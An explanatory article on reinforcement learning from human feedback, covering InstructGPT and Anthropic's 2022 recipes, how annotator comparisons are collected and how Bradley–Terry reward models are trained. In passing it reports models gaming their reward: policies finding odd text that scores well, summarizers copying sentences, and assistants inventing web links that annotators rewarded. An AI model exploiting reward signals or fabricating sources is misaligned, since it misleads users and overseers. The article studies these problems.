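# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for chat models, in English and in other languages

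## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People read two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which responses people will prefer, and the language model is then trained to write responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for the first ChatGPT in 2022, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

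### Why predicting text is not enough

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. A base model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, and the likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that reads "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. He also shows Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same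 base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

So the base model had learned the fact, but nothing in its training had taught it to answer a person with that fact alone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) likewise note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, was trained to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it returned three more requests for stories instead of a story.

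Making the model bigger does not fix this. Annotators (the people who judge or write responses, also called labelers, crowdworkers or raters) preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A carefully written prompt with examples helps. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred the feedback-trained model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with such a prompt 71% of the time.

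The obvious remedy is to train the model further on examples of good answers, using the same next-token exercise as before, so that it learns to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It helps a lot, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the example's. SFT also pushes the model towards every example in the set, including the poor ones, and never shows it what to avoid.

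A comparison is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. Comparing responses takes less skill than writing a good one, since people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written. Comparisons are also more consistent than marks out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

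People can't feasibly compare all the responses that a model produces during training. One training run by Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses, far more than anyone would pay people to read, and for the simplest tasks they had 5,000 human judgements. The reward model learns from the available judgements and scores the responses that nobody has read.

### One prompt through the procedure

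Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts include a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. As an illustration, we can suppose that this request passes through every stage.

First, an annotator writes such a story. The base model trains on this example and thousands of other request-answer pairs until it reliably answers requests. The result is the SFT model, whose bear stories are recognizable as stories but vary widely in quality.

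The SFT model then writes several versions, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. One version might leave out the seal, another might include everything but be dry, and a third might be complete and charming. An annotator ranks them, and every pair in the ranking counts as a comparison.

The next step is to train the reward model. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the part that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until it gives the charming story a higher number than the police report, and the police report a higher number than the story without a seal. After enough comparisons on enough prompts, it can score a bear story that no annotator has read, with some error.

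Reinforcement learning begins only at this stage. Another copy of the SFT model, now called the policy, writes a new story, and the reward model scores the story as a whole. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the policy's word choices somewhat more probable if the score was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse. This cycle repeats many thousands of times with other prompts and without an annotator. A deduction from the reward, called the KL penalty, grows as the policy diverges from the SFT model. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can find odd text that scores well but reads badly.

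OpenAI prepared a separate set of prompts for each stage: about 13,000 for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels. The last two stages can be repeated, with annotators comparing the improved policy's responses and a new reward model being trained on their comparisons.

### From simulated robots to chat

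The procedure is older than chat assistants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and about an hour of it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using the language model GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive tone with 5,000 comparisons, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts with 60,000. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarization in 2020 with larger models and 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter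 model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. Some of that advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Both chat recipes of 2022 follow this template.

The 2019 summaries were an early example of how much the results depend on the annotators. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Annotators had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and copied sentences are easy to check. They preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The training produced what the annotators rewarded, but it was less clear that these were good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving annotators detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular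 individual feedback.

### Two recipes from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 using the same three stages as in the bear story example: demonstrations, reward model, and PPO. In the same year, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method without a demonstration stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with the model and chose between two responses at each turn.

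A plain base model would handle such conversations poorly, so Anthropic needed a different starting point. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had described one. A base model acts a good deal like an assistant if a long enough prompt comes before the user's message. The researchers used a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations, which two of them had written without much planning. They then trained the prompt's effect into the model itself, a technique they named context distillation. They recorded the probabilities the base model assigned to each next token when it read a text with the prompt in front. Then they trained a second model to assign the same probabilities without the prompt, so that it behaved as if the 14 conversations were always there.

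| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Before the comparisons | SFT on written demonstrations | Context distillation from one long prompt |
| What annotators see | Four to nine responses to rank | Two responses at each turn of a conversation |
| What they judge | Mainly helpfulness, during training | Helpfulness and harmfulness, in separate datasets |
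| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Up to 52 billion parameters; Anthropic's term is "preference model" |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty, mixed with some ordinary text prediction | PPO with a very small KL penalty |
| Repetition | Most comparisons come from SFT models, some from PPO models | In the last phase, new reward models and policies about once a week |

Bai and colleagues regard context distillation as much closer to prompting than to a supervised stage. That is fair in terms of scale, since it uses 14 conversations, compared with about 13,000 prompts. Still, the conversations are hand-written examples of how an assistant should talk, so it would be more accurate to say that the Anthropic recipe uses very few demonstrations than that it uses none.

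### Where RLHF stands in 2026

Lambert calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training", which is everything done to a model after the large-scale text prediction. The main method alongside it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced. Developers tend to prefer such checks where they exist. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers chose them because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model, whose noise might obscure the signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference tuning, the family of methods to which RLHF belongs, as good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness, and often absent from training for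 reasoning and agent work. But no program can check qualities such as whether a bear story is charming. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Trinity Large preferred verifiable rewards for tasks with objective checks and used a learned reward model for the rest.

The human part of RLHF has also shrunk. In AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has more noise and less bias than AI data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that AI feedback may inherit the judge's biases. The term RLHF is now used more loosely as well. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has an RLHF stage that uses no new human labels. Instead, an existing open reward model scores responses to prompts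 from the dataset that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. Lambert still thinks that human data has not been replaced and expects larger projects to add it eventually, though he concedes that nobody has properly studied what it adds.

### Two open questions

Many parts of RLHF are now optional or exchangeable. Bai and colleagues thought that three stages were essential: collecting human feedback, training the preference model and reinforcement learning. Lambert observes that modern models trained with RLHF always go through supervised fine-tuning first, and some methods now work without a separate reward model.

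Another question is whether the method works in other languages and with other annotators. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, and its annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic got about 80% of its data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and used only workers based in the United States. It had tried the platform's international workforce and judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, and they don't claim that it captures "human values" more broadly.

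One early hint that the training generalizes beyond its data was that InstructGPT answered the French request for a frog story with a story in French. But Ouyang and colleagues picked that prompt as an illustration and did not count such cases. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

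## Collecting comparisons from annotators

Before collecting comparisons, a team has to decide where the prompts come from, which models answer them, how many answers to show, what to record, whom to hire as annotators and what instructions to give them. OpenAI and Anthropic differed from each other on most of these points in 2022. Meta made a third set of choices for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, and collected far more data than either company.

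| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly customers' requests, some by annotators | Annotators' own messages in a conversation | Annotators' own, simple at first and harder later |
| Task | Rank 4 to 9 responses | Choose between two at every turn | Choose between two |
| Strength of preference | Not part of the ranking | Eight-point scale, then reduced to a plain choice | Four levels |
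| Ties | Encouraged, then dropped | No tie button; weakest preferences dropped | No tie button; lowest level is "negligibly better / unsure" |
| Annotators | About 40 contractors, after a screening test | About 30 regular workers, chosen for their writing, and a wider group | Vendors' annotators, after four tests |
| Size | 33,207 training prompts, each with a ranking | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
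| Repetition | Little | Three rounds, the last with new models about weekly | 14 weekly batches |

### Where the prompts come from

Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out an early version of InstructGPT. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues dropped near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set. Annotators labeled 45.6% of the prompts as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as requests for ideas. Classification, which is common in academic test sets, made up 3.5%.

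A new project has no suitable prompts from users. People rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so annotators had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some imitated uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Annotators wrote about a fifth of the training prompts in the comparison data (6,623 of 33,207).

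Anthropic and Meta had annotators write all of the prompts, which removes some guesswork. Annotators who judge replies to a customer's prompt have to infer what the customer meant, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the inference can be wrong. But people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward the model for agreeing with them, a worry that Lambert reports and traces to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would avoid this, but it is hardly practical in a live conversation, where the next message depends on which response the annotator chose.

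### Which models write the responses

Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons for annotators use responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own style of wording. He adds that the need for this is not well documented.

Bai and colleagues changed the models that generated responses as their project went on. At first they had only the context-distilled model, which they used to collect 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful replies. In the second round they used rejection sampling, in which the model generated several candidate responses, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the first round's data selected among them. That round added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. The last round used models already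 trained with reinforcement learning and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming. Anthropic often had several of these models running at once, so a worker's choice between two responses could also help compare two models.

Meta made its two responses less alike by taking them from different versions of the model and by varying the temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

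### How many responses to show

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If an annotator ranks four bear stories in the order A, B, C, D, the ranking contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons, six times as many, while the annotator reads a little over twice as much text. OpenAI's 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties.

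These pairs give less information than the same number of separate judgements. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. In a ranking of nine responses, eight judgements between neighbors determine all 36 pairs, and an annotator who misreads the prompt may get most of the 36 wrong together. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response appeared in as many as eight training updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example.

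Meta showed annotators only two responses at a time, mainly because this let it collect a greater variety of prompts. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from whichever response the worker chose, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. These comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share a worker and usually a topic.

According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), asking annotators to choose between two responses tends to favor the more assertive or rhetorically striking one and hides finer differences of opinion. The paper recommends combining comparisons with ratings and written examples. OpenAI's interface already collected ratings. Annotators gave each response a quality score from one to seven and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as harmful advice, before ranking the set, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the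 rankings.

### Strength of preference and ties

Anthropic's workers chose on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points, four on each side and none in the middle. The instructions told them to pick a button near the middle if both responses were equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so the weakest buttons were in effect a tie option. They gave all the other comparisons equal weight. OpenAI openly encouraged ties and dropped them before training. Tie options are uncommon in human preference data, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes, because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two responses.

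Meta's annotators rated how much better their chosen response was than the other on a four-level scale: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta kept comparisons with the lowest rating in its data and used the ratings to train its reward models.

Some evidence suggests that weak preferences are less reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This figure was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers chose to test models only on the "much better" pairs. With 75 comparisons, the gap could easily be due to chance, but Meta also found that its annotators agreed more often when the two responses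 were clearly different.

As models improve, a team that discards weak preferences pays for more and more comparisons that it never uses. In Meta's data, the share of pairs at the lowest level of preference strength rose sharply over the batches, since two responses from a good model are often about equally good.

### Recruiting and instructing annotators

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them as annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Its researchers labeled a set of texts themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual or political, for example) and on how to rank responses. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the answers out of seven. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive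 speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question as a substitute for choosing a demographically varied team. It aimed for 75% agreement on the two labeling tests and six out of seven on the writing, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

Meta's tests were longer. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second included sensitive topics and ranking, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers. In the third, they graded and ranked responses and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they had to write responses to at least six prompts.

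Tests like these select people who already share the researchers' judgement, so the researchers' preferences become part of the data before any training comparisons are collected. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this, at least formally, by selecting annotators for their writing. They guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. They started with US workers on Mechanical Turk with the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. With a similar group from Upwork, there were about 30 regular annotators. Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, while the Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, were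 faster and supplied most of the comparisons.

Anthropic's data gives little support to the guess about good writers. The researchers had workers review one another's conversations and considered using each worker's performance as a reviewer to estimate the quality of that worker's own conversations, but the two matched poorly. This suggests that writing an interesting conversation and judging one are different skills, though the review scores were too noisy to refute the guess.

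The instructions differed just as much. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser control. Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, because a response that explains how to make a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe.

OpenAI gave annotators detailed instructions and revised them during the project. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying that these were what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. Under the evaluation instructions, if a user asks why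 Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response has to reject the premise, and saying that the reason is unclear is not enough. In borderline cases, OpenAI asked annotators to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

### Collecting again

As the policy improves, its responses become less like the ones people compared earlier, so the reward model needs new comparisons. Anthropic's last round of collection lasted about five weeks. Meta's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first batch to 249,356 in the fourteenth, as it added annotators and they gained experience.

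Few organizations can work like this. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a smaller one costs about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data ought to be visibly improving the model. The buyer needs its training and evaluation systems ready beforehand, because data that doesn't fit into them soon goes stale. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons are probably never used in a final model. He also says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts required until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

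### What agreement rates measure

The most common statistic about annotators is how often two of them make the same choice. OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons.

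A simple model of these figures assumes that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators are then both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². In this model, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% means about 76%. Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is worse than it sounds but still well above chance.

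Both assumptions are doubtful. Two bear stories may differ only in matters of taste. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to research in which disagreement came from ambiguous texts or differing values, and argues that how a team combines such judgements determines which interpretations the model learns. OpenAI's annotators don't seem to have been confused about the task either, since all 19 who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions were clear.

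The figures are also weak evidence of which team had the better annotators. OpenAI's unscreened group agreed more often than its screened one, which is hard to reconcile with agreement measuring quality unless the screening was useless or harmful. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative, because their preference model also did worse on them than on the full test set. When Anthropic's workers reviewed each other's choices, those who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so dismissing people for low agreement would have removed some of the most ambitious workers.

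The usual alternative is to mix in "golden" questions, whose answers researchers have settled in advance, and check each annotator's answers against them. Bai and colleagues found this hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) suggests using reward models to help choose the questions. In tests on six preference datasets, the models varied in average accuracy, but all of them closely matched the annotators on pairs where the models' confidence was very high. Questions chosen this way will catch a careless annotator, but they can't test judgement on close calls because the selection leaves those out.

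Annotators' random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's largest preference model learned from the crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Errors that annotators share don't cancel out, and they can raise the rate at which annotators agree with each other.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many errors are shared across annotators. People asked for a judgement often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question, especially on matters of value. In two RLHF datasets, the researchers found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points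 out of 100. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on which annotators are kept, but the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, since inconsistent annotators may also have different views.

### Where collection went wrong

Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses with links to web pages that did not exist. Bai and colleagues call these links probably one of the simplest lies to debunk, since one click would have exposed them. Anthropic had told the annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them, in a page of detailed instructions, that the assistant had no internet access and very often made up websites. But the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking, and a response with a source looks more helpful than one without. A reward model trained on such choices will give higher scores to responses with invented links.

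A second mistake was in the design of the red-teaming task. Workers had to choose the *more* harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. Anthropic wanted them to trick the model completely, which suited its other research on harmful behavior. The choices were still usable, since the response a worker passed over counts as the better one. But the conversations became steadily worse, so the data covered bad behavior thoroughly and contained much less of the good behavior the model was supposed to learn. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise letting workers steer towards the better response.

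Meta's safety data has a milder form of the same shortage. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one. Both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred response was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

The choice of vendor can also matter. Meta noticed that human-written example responses from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance. There is no obvious reason why this would not also apply to comparisons.

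### What makes preference data good

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied which properties of a comparison matter most in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance hardly changed when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the preferred ones fixed. It rose consistently when they improved only the preferred responses, and it also rose when they improved both and kept the gap between them the same. They conclude that pairs with a wide gap in quality help mainly because the better response in such a pair tends to be very good.

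Their mathematical analysis explains why. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt *x* are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, then the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π_DPO(*y* | *x*) ∝ (π_w(*y* | *x*) / π_l(*y* | *x*))^(1/β) × π_ref(*y* | *x*),

where π_ref is the model before this training and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. Training makes a response *y* more likely to the extent that it is commoner among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model itself, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the trained policy simply reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. In that case it can't do better than the responses people picked. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO gives no push at all towards an excellent response that never appears in the comparisons. Real networks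 are less strict, because training on one response affects similar ones, but the result fits Anthropic's experience with red-teaming: people's choices between poor responses are a weak guide to what a good one looks like. It may apply less fully to training with a reward model, which also has to recognize the bad responses that the policy tries out along the way.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five widely used open datasets with an independent reward model. The model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the recorded preferences in four of them. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which covers computer code, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot. The researchers treat the mismatches as a sign of mislabeled data, but reward models also make mistakes, and 70 to 80% is about how often OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other. Some of the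 labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The filtering experiment is stronger evidence. Djuhera and colleagues first kept only clearly written prompts and pairs in which the reward model agreed with the label. The resulting mix did worse than the best existing dataset on coding and on following precise instructions, apparently because the filter had removed too many useful examples. They then added back about 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, with some information requests and reasoning tasks. The final mix was 30% smaller than the best existing dataset, yet all eight models they tried had a higher average score across 14 benchmarks when trained on it. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 53.96 to 56.04. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, so the gain doesn't show that people would like the responses better.

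Such experiments are hard to repeat on the kind of data that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collected. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

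## Training the reward model

Annotators record that they preferred the charming bear story to the dry one, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each story. Reward models learn to assign scores from these comparisons using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items compared in pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that every response has some positive strength s, and that response A beats response B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). A response twice as strong as its rival then wins two times out of three. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the usual trick is to write the strength as e^r and let the network output the score r. This gives

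P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The second step divides the top and bottom by e^(r_A). The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the canonical formulation, but the formulation makes the strong assumption that one number per response is enough. It can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also can't distinguish a pair of responses that evenly splits annotators with strong preferences from a pair to which they are all indifferent, since both get a score gap of zero.

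Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair, some annotators preferred one response and some the other in 45.64% of pairs. The paper introduces a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. This model averaged 66.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model. The gain is real but modest, and most reward models still output a single number.

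### The loss

Training looks for the network parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues write the quantity to minimize, the loss, as

loss(θ) = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))].

- x is the prompt, y_w is the response the annotator preferred (w for "winner") and y_l is the other one.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, and r_θ(x, y) is the score that the network gives to response y.
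- σ(…) is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made. Its natural logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The minus sign makes the loss positive.
- E is the average over the dataset of comparisons.
- K is the number of responses that the annotator ranked. Dividing by the number of pairs stops longer rankings from counting more than shorter ones.

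Suppose the reward model scores the charming story 2 and the dry one 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the charming story. If the annotator does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator prefers the dry story, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

Training then widens or narrows the gap, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the outcome the annotator didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A comparison that the model already predicts with confidence therefore hardly changes it, while a surprising one changes it a lot. Annotators' misclicks are often surprising in this sense, so they can have a large effect on the model.

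The loss also lets the model learn how strong a preference is from choices alone. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer the charming story, the average loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1. A wider gap would increase the loss on the 27 other judgements by more than it reduced the loss on the 73. In practice, most pairs have only one judgement, so the model has to learn the strength of a preference from many similar pairs.

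### Only differences matter

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For example, scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts, such as a bear story and a recipe. A bear story with a score of 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1.

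Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores directly, so it helps if a score of zero has a clear meaning. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the demonstrations written by annotators averaged 0. A positive score then meant that a response was rated better than the average demonstration.

The scale of the scores, unlike their zero point, carries information, because doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% chance that a rater prefers one response into an 88% chance. Bai and colleagues use this to convert their scores to Elo points, the rating system from chess, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Meta gave up this interpretation when it standardized the scores before reinforcement learning to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty.

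### Starting point, batches and epochs

In their main text, Ouyang and colleagues describe a reward model that starts from the SFT model, but they report in an appendix that the final one started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with extra training on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3 worked about as well. They used this one reward model for chat models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have been more accurate, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required far more compute.

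Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge can't detect when the chat model is making something up, and may reward it for doing so.

The starting model matters more in some subjects than in others. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several open models, using the same data. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

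OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together, which stopped the overfitting and also saved computation. With nine ranked responses, the model processes each response once, instead of the eight times needed if the pairs were separate. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

OpenAI and Meta both trained their reward models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) because further passes led to overfitting. That became the standard advice, but Malik and colleagues found that it doesn't always hold. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained for two epochs, and several of the models that later did well in reinforcement learning were also trained for more than one.

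### Meta's margin and its two reward models

Meta's annotators had rated how much better the preferred response was, and Meta put this rating into the loss by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m).

The margin is large when one response is rated "significantly better" and small when the two are close. A margin of 1 raises the loss for a score gap of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69, the same loss as for a 50/50 guess, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta reports that this made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. However, the widened gaps no longer translate directly into probabilities.

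Meta also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, since a single model may perform poorly when the more helpful response is less safe. Bai and colleagues had found that a preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. They trained a single model on a mixture of data for both, which worked better as models got larger.

Meta also mixed the training data for its two reward models. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's data, and they helped most on pairs where both responses were safe. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low.

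### How accurate reward models are

Researchers usually test a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the held-out group. All the annotators had passed the same screening, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the models would do with a very different group.

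Meta's results depend heavily on how clear the preference was:

| Annotator's rating | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

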